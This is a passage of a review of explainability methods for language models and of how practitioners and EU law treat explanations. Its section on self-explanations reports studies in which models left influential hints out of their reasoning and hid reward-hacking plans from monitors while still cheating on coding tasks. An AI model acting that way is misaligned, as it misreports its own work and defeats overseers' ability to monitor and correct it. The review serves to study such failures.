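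These computing demands also affect research. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, ran Kernel SHAP on image models but not on larger language models because it required too much computation. Deiseroth and colleagues tried LIME and SHAP but abandoned them, largely because of computing time. So there are few direct comparisons between the tools practitioners know and those that might replace them.

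### AtMan: less memory, but still one run per token

AtMan leaves the prompt unchanged and reduces the model's attention to one token at a time. It multiplies that token's attention scores by 1 − f in every layer, with f set to 0.9, and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. In one example, the prompt was "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the answer was "fries". Before any suppression, "fries" had a cross-entropy (negative log-probability) of 1.72, or a probability of about 18 percent. Suppressing "burgers" produced the highest score, 14.2.

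AtMan needs only about as much memory as an ordinary run of the model. Deiseroth and colleagues gave a 6-billion-parameter model questions about short passages and checked whether AtMan highlighted the part of the passage that contained the answer. AtMan's mean average precision was 73.7 percent, compared with 72.7 percent for the best gradient-based method and 49.5 percent for Integrated Gradients.

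In a test with 144 image tokens, however, AtMan took one to three seconds of computing, about ten times as long as the gradient-based method. A 4,000-token prompt would need about 4,000 runs, as many as deleting each token in turn. Deiseroth and colleagues suggest suppressing whole paragraphs instead of single tokens.

In AtMan's formula, multiplying a token's attention score by 0.1 weakens the token only if the score is positive. A score of −4 becomes −0.4, which gives the token more attention. AtMan may still work well on average, but it does not always suppress the tokens it is meant to suppress.

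AtMan's good results came from a test of plausibility, which measured how well its highlights matched passages that people had marked. Achtibat and colleagues ran deletion tests on Llama 2 7B, comparing the effects of removing the highest-scored tokens first and the lowest-scored tokens first. On film reviews, AtMan's result was −0.20, worse than the −0.01 for randomly assigned token scores.

### AttnLRP: three passes instead of thousands

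AttnLRP passes the model's output backward through the network, dividing it at each layer among the parts that contributed to it. Where the network adds numbers, each gets a share in proportion to its contribution. Where it multiplies two numbers, each gets half. The shares that reach the input are the token scores.

This takes about as much computing as one gradient calculation. A memory-saving version needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however long the prompt is, while deleting tokens one at a time needs a pass for each token. AttnLRP was also the most faithful method in the deletion tests by Achtibat and colleagues:

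| Method | Film reviews | Predicting the next word in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| CP-LRP, an earlier variant | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 |
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |

Higher is better. The low score for Integrated Gradients is notable because Kancharla recommends it to practitioners after tests on a much smaller classifier.

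AttnLRP's scores can depend on details that make no difference to the output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. AttnLRP gives the three numbers scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. Setting any of the numbers to zero would change the result by 24, so there is no good reason to rank one above another.

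You et al. also found that CP-LRP, which passes no credit through the attention weights, matched the effects of deleting single words better than AttnLRP did on a BERT review classifier. The two teams used different models and tests, so both results could be right, but AttnLRP is not clearly the better choice for someone who wants to know what would happen without a given word. Bakish, Zimerman et al. (2025) add in *Revisiting LRP* that methods of this type ignore how transformers encode each token's position.

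### Tracing an answer through the model's reasoning

FlashTrace, the method introduced by Pan and colleagues, addresses both the length of answers and the problem of written reasoning. It explains a whole stretch of text in one pass by adding up the internal signals that each earlier token sends to it. It then takes the reasoning tokens that got high scores and explains those in the same way. With one such extra step, the final score of a prompt token is

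w = w₀ + ρ × w₁

where w₀ is its share of the credit for the answer, ρ is the share that went to the reasoning, and w₁ is the prompt token's share of the credit for that reasoning. For instance, suppose the prompt as a whole gets 10 percent of the credit for the answer, the reasoning gets 90 percent, and the prompt gets 40 percent of the credit for the reasoning. The prompt's total is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 46 percent.

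For a 5,000-token output, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, while the fastest older method took more than 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues also tested FlashTrace on a puzzle that requires the model to follow a chain of assignments, such as "X = 5" and "Y = X". In one version, the tenth of tokens that FlashTrace ranked highest included 69.8 percent of the relevant ones, compared with 21.2 percent for AttnLRP.

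A version of FlashTrace that traces every reasoning token separately had deletion scores about 6 to 10 percent better, but it took 11.2 seconds on a set of reasoning questions instead of FlashTrace's 0.72. When the model had to find eight facts at once, FlashTrace ranked only 7.5 percent of the relevant tokens in the top tenth, fewer than expected by chance. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) notes that FlashTrace follows the reasoning back through only a limited number of steps. And because FlashTrace never gives negative scores, it can't show that a sentence in the prompt counted against the answer.

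A newer method, *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), does give negative scores. It runs the model on the original prompt and again with the chosen tokens masked, then divides the difference in F among those tokens. Gradients alone can't do this accurately, because they describe only tiny changes. If part of a network squares its input, and masking changes that input from 3 to 1, the output falls by 8. The gradient at 3 is 6, which over a change of 2 would predict a fall of 12. DeltaTrace uses the average slope between the two points, (9 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 4, which gives exactly 8.

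On an 8-billion-parameter model, DeltaTrace had the best results on 10 of 13 tasks under one deletion measure and 11 of 13 under another. In a timing test with 16 examples, it was about as fast as FlashTrace and used slightly less memory. Its scores add up to the total change in F, but this doesn't guarantee that each score is right. When its reference values are zero, its product rule gives the same two conflicting sets of scores for 2 × 3 × 4 as AttnLRP's rule does.

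The comparison by Liang and colleagues, which used examples released by Pan and colleagues, also casts doubt on part of the earlier ranking. FlashTrace still beat AttnLRP on the deletion measures for every task and at finding facts in long texts, but AttnLRP found more of the relevant tokens in three of the four versions of the assignment puzzle. In the version where FlashTrace had led by 69.8 to 21.2 percent, AttnLRP led by 83.4 to 72.4. The two teams counted the relevant tokens somewhat differently, which probably explains much of the reversal. On 48 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts, AttnLRP found all the supporting facts for 87.5 percent, DeltaTrace for 85.4 percent and FlashTrace for 75 percent, so AttnLRP led DeltaTrace by only one question.

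These methods make it practical to explain long answers, but it is too early to say which is the most faithful. Both teams used models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. None of the papers on AtMan, AttnLRP, FlashTrace or DeltaTrace reports asking practitioners whether the explanations met their needs. The teams measured speed, memory use, deletion effects and overlap with marked evidence. A practitioner who found SHAP too slow therefore has reason to try these methods, but one whose clients can't read word scores has little reason to expect an improvement.

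### Keeping the software working

Faster methods may worsen the problem of poorly maintained libraries that the experts complained about. SHAP and LIME need only a model's inputs and outputs, so the same basic procedure works when a company changes models. Methods that trace signals through a network need a rule for each kind of calculation inside it. Lee and colleagues note that such methods require model-specific designs, which makes them harder to adapt.

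Some newer models replace part of the usual attention mechanism with a running memory that the model updates at every token. For DeltaTrace, Liang and colleagues had to derive separate formulas for passing scores back through that memory before they could explain such a model. A company that switched to another new design might have to wait for someone to derive formulas for that design too.

AttnLRP has a public library, LXT, which is under active development according to its documentation. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how quickly the developers add new models or fix faults. Before adopting a tool, a company could check the date of the last release and whether the tool supports its exact model. It could also run a simple test, such as deleting the highest-scoring words and comparing the effects with the scores.

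### Self-explanations

The cheapest alternative is to ask the model why it gave its answer. For the 4,000-token prompt and 500-token answer, a 300-token self-explanation would cost about 3 cents at the same illustrative prices. This method works through any interface, needs no special software and produces an explanation in ordinary language.

An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. Reasoning written before the answer can, because the model reads it while producing the answer, but the model may also use information that it never writes down.

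Researchers test for this by introducing a known influence on the model's answer. For example, they add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor prefers option C, and select the cases in which the hint changes the answer. A faithful explanation of those answers should mention the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. Both models are now old, and the test covers only influences that researchers thought to introduce.

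Training can make written reasoning less faithful. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025) penalized a model for writing about plans to cheat on coding tasks. It learned to hide the plans and still cheated. Google (*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, October 2026) described a similar effect in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, and Baker and colleagues also advise against strong pressure of this kind.

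If a company tries to make a model's explanations more satisfying by training it to avoid ones that customers dislike, the model may learn to leave out the real reasons instead of changing how it decides. An insurer's chatbot, for example, could never mention a customer's postcode but still rely on it.

Newer models have not solved the problem. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. Written reasoning can still reveal a great deal, but if it doesn't mention a factor, that is weak evidence that the model ignored it.

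Practitioners can check some self-explanations. If a chatbot writes that it rejected a claim because the form arrived late, an employee can change the date and run the prompt again. If the model still rejects the claim, lateness was not the deciding reason, although it could have been one of several sufficient reasons. Where the model's output probabilities are available, a developer could also estimate how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and compare the two. If the answer depends mostly on the postcode and the explanation mostly on the date, the explanation may not give the real reason for the rejection. This comparison is unreliable if the attribution method produces inaccurate scores.

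No study covered here measured practitioners' satisfaction with self-explanations in particular. Some people surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues had used explanations produced with a language model, but the results do not separate their answers from the rest. The experiments in which people liked written explanations did not test practitioners. Even unfaithful self-explanations would probably please people who find word scores hard to read.

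### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain an output by what happens inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as understanding models more richly and controlling them more reliably. The attraction for practitioners is an explanation in terms of concepts, such as "the model treated the dates as inconsistent", instead of thousands of word scores.

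In a simple example from Achtibat and colleagues, the small model Phi-1.5 completed the prompt "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". The researchers used AttnLRP to find an internal unit that responded to texts about cold. When they switched off that unit and strongly activated another associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This shows that the units can affect the answer, but not that they fully explain it, since a strong enough change in many parts of a model might alter its output.

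Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. In its basic form, training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ |zᵢ|

where h is the internal state, ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and zᵢ is the strength of feature i. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features, with λ setting the balance. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. A feature active on "refund", "return" and "money back" might get the label "refunds". The label is an interpretation and can be wrong.

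Two studies in 2025 found that sparse autoencoder features were less useful than researchers had hoped. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe, a simple weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, did better than sparse autoencoder features, especially on kinds of prompt missing from the training data. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting concepts in a model and of steering its output toward them. Simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at both, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering.

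These results seriously weaken the case for sparse autoencoders when a company already knows what it wants to detect, because a probe is cheaper and more accurate. They are less damaging to the use of sparse autoencoders for exploration, because both studies tested concepts that researchers had chosen in advance, while a developer investigating a strange output may not know what to look for.

Researchers have since developed transcoders, which imitate the calculation a layer performs instead of only describing its state. This makes it easier to follow how one feature leads to another. An open library, circuit-tracer, lets other people map these connections. Barez and colleagues propose common standards for evaluating such work and provide code examples. But they still list many problems with sparse autoencoders, including duplicate features and features that change depending on the random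 seed used in training.

### A test on a real failure

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried several of these tools on a problem that a company might have. A language model with 7 billion parameters browsed live websites. At each step, it had to choose from a list of possible actions, such as clicking a particular link. In 32.6 percent of 2,071 actions, it chose something that was not on the list, often a search box that did not exist.

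The team trained a linear probe to predict these errors from the model's internal state before the model wrote anything. The probe's AUC was 0.80, meaning it would score a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen valid action 80 percent of the time. Early warning could be useful, but once the model has written its action, a few lines of ordinary code can catch every such error by checking the action against the list.

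Steering was more impressive. A probe also gives a direction in the model's internal state that separates errors from valid actions, and the team pushed the state along one such direction as the model wrote. This corrected 85 percent of the errors and turned 7 percent of the valid actions into errors. At those rates, 1,000 actions with 326 errors would end up with about 96. (A corrected action is one that is on the list, which need not be the right one for the task.)

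The tools were much worse at showing why the errors happened:

- When the researchers adjusted selected parts of the network, the best combination fixed only 8.9 percent of errors. Another fixed 5.9 percent and broke 27.6 percent of valid actions.
- The list of actions clearly influenced the model's choice, but the team could not identify what about the list led to an error. In half of the valid steps, the model had used the same value earlier and could recover it from its history when the researchers corrupted the list.
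- An existing sparse autoencoder gave no clearly interpretable features. Those that best separated errors from valid actions mostly had no obvious connection to the problem.

The steering also lost much of its effect when the researchers changed the text format of the list of actions, so a company that used it would have to retest it after every change to its prompts. This is one failure in one fairly small model, so other cases may be easier. The researchers suggest that autoencoders trained on agents' own activity would work better than those trained on ordinary text.

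A developer who only wants fewer errors might be satisfied with steering. But most of the experts Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted to justify outputs to other people, and a direction in a model's internal state would mean nothing to a client. None of the studies of practitioners covered here measured satisfaction with mechanistic interpretability, and Lee and colleagues list user-centered presentation among the open problems for interpretation research. A useful first study could give developers the same faulty model with SHAP, a self-explanation or a set of internal features, then record how satisfied they were and whether they found the fault.

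## Explanations that lead to no action, and unclear legal requirements

An explanation can be fast, faithful and easy to read and still not affect what anyone does. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that explanations are often "generated and discarded" without guiding any meaningful action. Their survey supports this only in part. Some respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their work, but most reported benefits, and the published results do not show how often anyone acted on an explanation. Studies of people at work give a better idea of why explanations go unused.

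### From a highlighted word to a repair

Suppose an insurer's classifier flags a claim letter as probable fraud, and SHAP gives the highest score to "Scanfast", the name of a scanning company in the letter's footer. The name has nothing to do with honesty, so the classifier may be relying on a spurious cue, a pattern that happened to accompany fraud in the training data. The team can't fix this yet. It first needs answers to several more questions, shown here with invented results:

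| Question | How the team could find out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the name affect this decision? | Delete it and run the classifier again | The probability of fraud falls from 81% to 34% |
| How many decisions does it affect? | Do the same for all 400 letters with the name, out of last month's 10,000 | The classifier no longer flags 90 of them |
| Are those decisions wrong? | Have investigators check the 90 claims | 81 are honest |
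| Where did the pattern come from? | Search the training data | One branch used Scanfast and forwarded mostly suspicious claims |
| Does a repair work? | Remove the footers, retrain, and test the new classifier on the same letters | The 81 errors fall to 12, but the classifier now relies partly on the branch's postcode |

The highlight prompted the first test but answered none of the later questions. The third question is especially important because, if 81 of the 90 claims had been fraudulent, removing the name would probably have made the classifier worse, even if the cue looked odd.

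The team also needs something it can change. If it has the training data, it can remove the footers and retrain the model. If it bought the model from a supplier, it may only be able to strip the footer from each letter or have an employee review the affected claims. A claims handler may be unable to do any of this and needs a way to report the problem to someone who can.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that most explainability methods reveal something about a model without specifying which part of the system someone could modify, who has the authority to do so, and within what limits. A developer might want to change the training data, while a safety expert might want to impose a rule but have no authority to retrain the model. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can be impossible to act on. For example, a rejected applicant who learns that the model would have accepted someone ten years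 younger cannot change their age.

### Who used explanations inside organizations

An early study, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), found that explanations were mostly used by engineers. It is based on interviews with about 50 people at roughly 30 organizations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explainability tools, and many of them hoped the tools would help with debugging. The other 30 or so described how their organizations had used explanations.

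In this second group, the most common users were machine learning engineers, who checked models before deployment. Of the eight selected uses the paper lists, five served engineers, three served experts such as loan officers and content moderators, and none served the people affected by the decisions.

The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations inside the organization. Explanations often conflicted with the views of domain experts, whose judgment most organizations treated as the truth, and some reflected spurious correlations. Certain kinds took too long to compute in real time or risked revealing private data. Many organizations also had no clear way to decide why they wanted an explanation. Executives had promoted explainability as a principle, and sometimes it "simply became a checkbox".

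Engineers in some of these organizations did act on explanations, using surprising ones to look for faults. This finding is now mainly of historical interest, because the interviews took place before chatbots were common and only two of the eight listed uses, detecting malicious reviews and analyzing sentiment, probably involved text. Most of the organizations in the second group also belonged to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops good practices for AI, so they may have been unusually interested in explanations.

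*Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) found even less use in the news industry. The study is based on interviews with 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organizations about systems that recommend articles. No organization explicitly reported using explainability algorithms, but one participant thought the engineers on their team "probably use everything", so some use may have gone unreported. Some engineers debugged by picking a few users and checking their recommendations by hand. Participants who were open to showing readers explanations in the future often had more urgent work, such as fixing data infrastructure.

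Three participants described dashboards or similar displays that they used with editors. One used a dashboard to show colleagues that the recommender was not doing what they had asked. Editors can act on this information because they help write the rules that constrain the recommendations. A chart of how often the system breaks a rule shows them which rule needs attention, while a list of influential article features might not.

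### Two toolkits for people who work with language models

Two master's theses at Delft University of Technology tested explanations on the kind of work practitioners do with language models. The first, *Developing a user-centered explainability tool to support the NLP Data Scientist* (Nelen, 2024), was a project at the scientific publisher Elsevier. Nelen interviewed data scientists about their needs, then built a tool that showed how uncertain a model was, which input tokens influenced it, and why it chose one token instead of another.

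Nelen evaluated each of these techniques with the Explanation Satisfaction Scale described earlier. The tool fitted the data scientists' workflow and helped them understand the model, but the explanations did not give them the insights they needed for their main goals of improving the model's accuracy and acting on their error analysis. This finding closely matches the complaint that explanations are interesting but lead to no action, though it comes from a small project with a single fairness dataset.

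The second thesis, *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models* (Beekman, 2026), likens debugging to medical diagnosis. A symptom is a fault that anyone can see in the output, such as an invented date in a summary. A sign is evidence that usually takes a tool or expertise to find, such as high scores for irrelevant tokens. Symptoms and signs that repeatedly occur together form a failure pattern, which the practitioner can try to explain. Beekman also separates the knowledge a task requires from the knowledge the model has, because a model that lacks a fact needs a different repair from one that has the fact but fails to use it.

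Beekman built a prototype toolkit around these ideas. It could run a model on test examples, score the outputs, apply explanation methods such as AttnLRP, and show two runs side by side. Users could also tag symptoms and write reports. Eight practitioners tried the toolkit on diagnostic tasks about summarizing and simplifying text. They thought aloud as they worked and discussed the experience afterward, and Beekman sorted their comments into themes.

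All eight ran an ordinary evaluation of the model to establish a baseline before trying anything more detailed. They built confidence by combining examples, metrics and explanations rather than relying on any single result. They typically compared runs to test an idea about what was wrong.

Three things limited how far users got with the toolkit. They had too little guidance on what a method's output meant and what to do about it. The toolkit also lacked support for moving from one step to the next, such as refining a test and repeating it. Finally, limits on what the platform could run interrupted their work, and these limits were not made clear to them.

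The participants rated the toolkit on the User Experience Questionnaire, which compares products with a benchmark. Its overall attractiveness was "Good", and its efficiency and dependability were above average, but its perspicuity (how easy it is to understand and learn) was below average. On NASA's Task Load Index, participants reported a low to moderate total workload, mostly from mental effort and time pressure, and fairly low frustration.

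With only eight participants, some of these ratings are unreliable. Efficiency and dependability had a Cronbach's alpha, the measure of consistency described earlier, below the usual threshold of 0.70. Alpha was negative for novelty, which happens when answers that should rise and fall together tend to move in opposite directions. Alpha was high for perspicuity, but participants differed widely in how clear they found the toolkit.

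The platform limits may be specific to this prototype, but the difficulty of interpreting outputs is likely to be more general, since Nelen's users had a similar problem with a different tool. This difficulty suggests that putting many methods in one convenient place would not be enough to satisfy practitioners. The ratings apply to the toolkit as a whole, so they don't show whether anyone was satisfied with AttnLRP.

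### Testing instead of explaining

Many teams improve language model applications without explaining individual outputs. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners who built products such as banking chatbots and tools that summarize call center conversations. When users or colleagues found a failure, the team typically added a rule to the prompt (the written instructions the model receives with every request) and then checked whether the outputs improved. One participant had spent two months only adjusting prompts.

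The practitioners kept test sets of inputs that had caused trouble or might. Some sorted these into easy, medium and hard cases to make sure a new prompt did not break something simple. Others included irrelevant questions, abusive messages or mentions of a client's competitors. The test sets were often informal lists in a shared document.

Most day-to-day checks were quick and intuitive. In one team, three developers spent an hour or two trying about 100 queries and settled on the prompt if the results looked good. Formal evaluation, in which people label every output, gave more reliable numbers for clients and managers but took far longer. One participant's team could do human review only about once a month.

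The interview questions were about finding and fixing failures, so the answers don't show that practitioners tried explanations and rejected them. They do show that a team can often repair a system without knowing why it failed. If the insurer used a prompted language model instead of a trained classifier, an employee could add "Ignore headers and footers" in a few seconds and rerun the 400 letters. Unlike word scores for a single letter, the results would show how often the problem occurred and whether the repair worked.

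Testing finds only failures that appear in the test set. The footer caused 81 errors in 10,000 letters, so if the insurer checked 100 letters at random, it would have about a 44 percent chance of seeing none of them (0.9919¹⁰⁰). An explanation of one affected letter could reveal the cue. It therefore makes sense to use explanations to suggest tests, then use the results to decide what to change.

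Lee and Kahng built a system to make testing more thorough. It generates difficult inputs, and when the model gets one wrong, the developer explains why. The system then generates similar inputs to check whether the problem recurs, suggests a change to the prompt, and keeps all the labeled examples for later tests. In simulations of content moderation, 63.5 percent of the inputs it generated exposed a failure, compared with 49.7 percent when a model was simply asked for inputs that would cause failures and 3.1 percent when it was asked for typical ones.

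Sixteen people also compared the system with a simpler version. With the full system, they wrote more specific prompts, built larger test sets and were more satisfied. The only explanations were the developers' own reasons for calling an answer wrong, and each had an obvious use because it could become a new rule.

### Goals before methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues blame the lack of action on the order in which researchers work. In their view, researchers invent methods before deciding what an explanation is for, so nobody can tell whether a new method is an improvement. Of the 617 papers they analyzed, 77 percent proposed a new method but only 11 percent formally defined any goal of explanation. (The language model that sorted the papers agreed with the researchers in 22 of 25 spot checks.)

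They want researchers to state what they are explaining, to whom and why, and to make claims that an experiment could refute. They also recommend checking whether automated scores predict success at a real task. For example, researchers could test whether explanations with better faithfulness scores help teams find problems like the Scanfast footer sooner. If not, practitioners have no reason to switch methods for a better score.

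One of the three objections the paper considers is that current methods are too flawed to build on, so researchers should drop them and explore new ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that they want goals and tests for future methods, not just theorems about old ones. Another objection is that inventing methods benefits practitioners quickly, while foundational work may take years. They answer that clear principles would eventually bring larger gains and avoid wasted effort. This is plausible but still a prediction, and LIME has helped people find real faults without an agreed definition of explanation.

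The last objection is that successful methods in deep learning came before the theory. They reply that deep learning models made measurably better predictions, which was a clear sign of progress, and that explainability has no such sign. This is their most convincing point. It also suggests that the field may not need to agree on what an explanation is if it has a good measure of whether explanations help with a particular task.

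Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose such a standard in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call research actionable if its insights lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability research. They judge it by how concrete the proposed action is and how well it has been tested. "This could help detect bias" would score low on both. "Remove the footers" is concrete but untested, and a trial in which errors fell from 81 to 12 would score high on both.

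This standard is demanding, because an explanation would deserve little credit if the insurer's routine error review would have found the footer anyway. Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives, such as changing the prompt or retraining the model, and not only with each other. They acknowledge that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that interpretability does better.

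They give several reasons why so little research meets the standard. Conferences accept papers for new methods without requiring a demonstrated use, and reviewers may dismiss practical work as "merely engineering". Many experiments use small models and artificial tasks. Most methods also require access to a model's weights and specialized knowledge that few outsiders have. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8 percent of submissions had at least one reviewer who described the work as insufficiently actionable.

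Some explanations do lead to action. In one study, developers estimated how each training example affected a robot's behavior, removed the harmful examples, and got state-of-the-art results with only 33 percent of the original data. The action was obvious because the method identified examples they could delete.

Some researchers object that science should follow curiosity, since nobody can predict which findings will be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this for individual projects and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible. For tools sold or recommended to practitioners, though, the stricter standard that explanations should lead to action seems right. That standard fits less well when an explanation is meant to justify a decision to someone else, as most of the 15 experts wanted. A rejected job applicant may be entitled to an explanation even if it changes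 neither the model nor the decision.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. As Bhatt and colleagues quote it, people subject to automated decisions must have access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have significant effects, and requires safeguards such as the right to have a person intervene.

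The AI Act adds duties for two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first, listed in the Act's Annex III, includes systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The list would normally cover a model that ranks job applicants but not one that sorts film reviews. The second group is certain AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

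These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of them:

| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 | Meaningful information for people subject to automated decisions | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits and safeguards for fully automated decisions with significant effects | May 2018 |
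| AI Act, Article 13 | Systems transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, 2 August 2028 for products |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight that guards against relying too much on the output | Same dates as Article 13 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation, on request, of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | 2 August 2026, with a possible exception for existing systems |

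Article 86 covers most Annex III systems, but not those for critical infrastructure. Its starting date is unclear. The postponement does not mention Article 86, so the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 applies. But under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new deadlines only if their design changes significantly after those deadlines. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) Read literally, Article 111 would also exempt most current systems from Article 86. A court might read it differently, and the GDPR applies either way.

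None of these provisions requires SHAP, token scores or any particular level of faithfulness. Article 13 covers information for the organization that uses a system, so technical information might be acceptable if its staff can interpret it. Article 86 covers explanations for the person affected, who would probably learn little from 400 token scores. A company might comply with Article 86 by stating which qualifications decided a job application and how much weight the recruiter gave to the model's ranking. The statement would have to be true, so the company would still need some evidence of what the model relied on.

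### Experts who cannot tell what is enough

*From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) draws on interviews with eight people about explainability under the AI Act, held between December 2024 and March 2025. The interviewees worked in Europe in law, compliance, consulting, AI research and related fields, and all but one were in the private sector. Dhaini had also led the interviews with the 15 experts.

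The participants' main complaint was that the Act is vague. One said that it "does not specify what exactly counts as transparent or interpretable". Several worried that companies would respond with superficial explanations that formally satisfied the rules but helped nobody. They also mentioned a shortage of technical skills and a loss of accuracy when models have to be interpretable. One considered SHAP too technical for most end users.

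The participants suggested clearer standards, separate rules for each industry, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test a system under a regulator's supervision. Rules for each industry would probably help most with explanations, because a doctor and a loan applicant need different information.

The interviews may overstate how confusing the law is. The researchers asked directly whether any of the Act's explainability requirements were unclear, and told participants that explainability was considered essential to complying with the Act. Only eight of the 50 people they contacted took part. The paper also attributes the same remark about sandboxes to two participants, so its attributions aren't reliable enough to count how many people held each opinion.

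However, the European Union has since confirmed part of the complaint. The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties cites late standards and guidance as one reason for the delay. The extra time will help practitioners only if the guidance arrives well before the new deadlines and includes examples of acceptable explanations.

It is hard to tell how much legal uncertainty contributes to dissatisfaction with explainability methods. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, only 8.8 percent of respondents named compliance as a goal, but most were academics, who seldom answer to a regulator. The 15 experts listed unclear legal requirements among their challenges, although their interviews ended in September 2024, less than two months after the AI Act entered into force. The effect could be large for practitioners who need to comply. If they don't know what the law requires, they can't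 know whether SHAP is "sufficient", and may answer "no" even if a regulator would later accept it.
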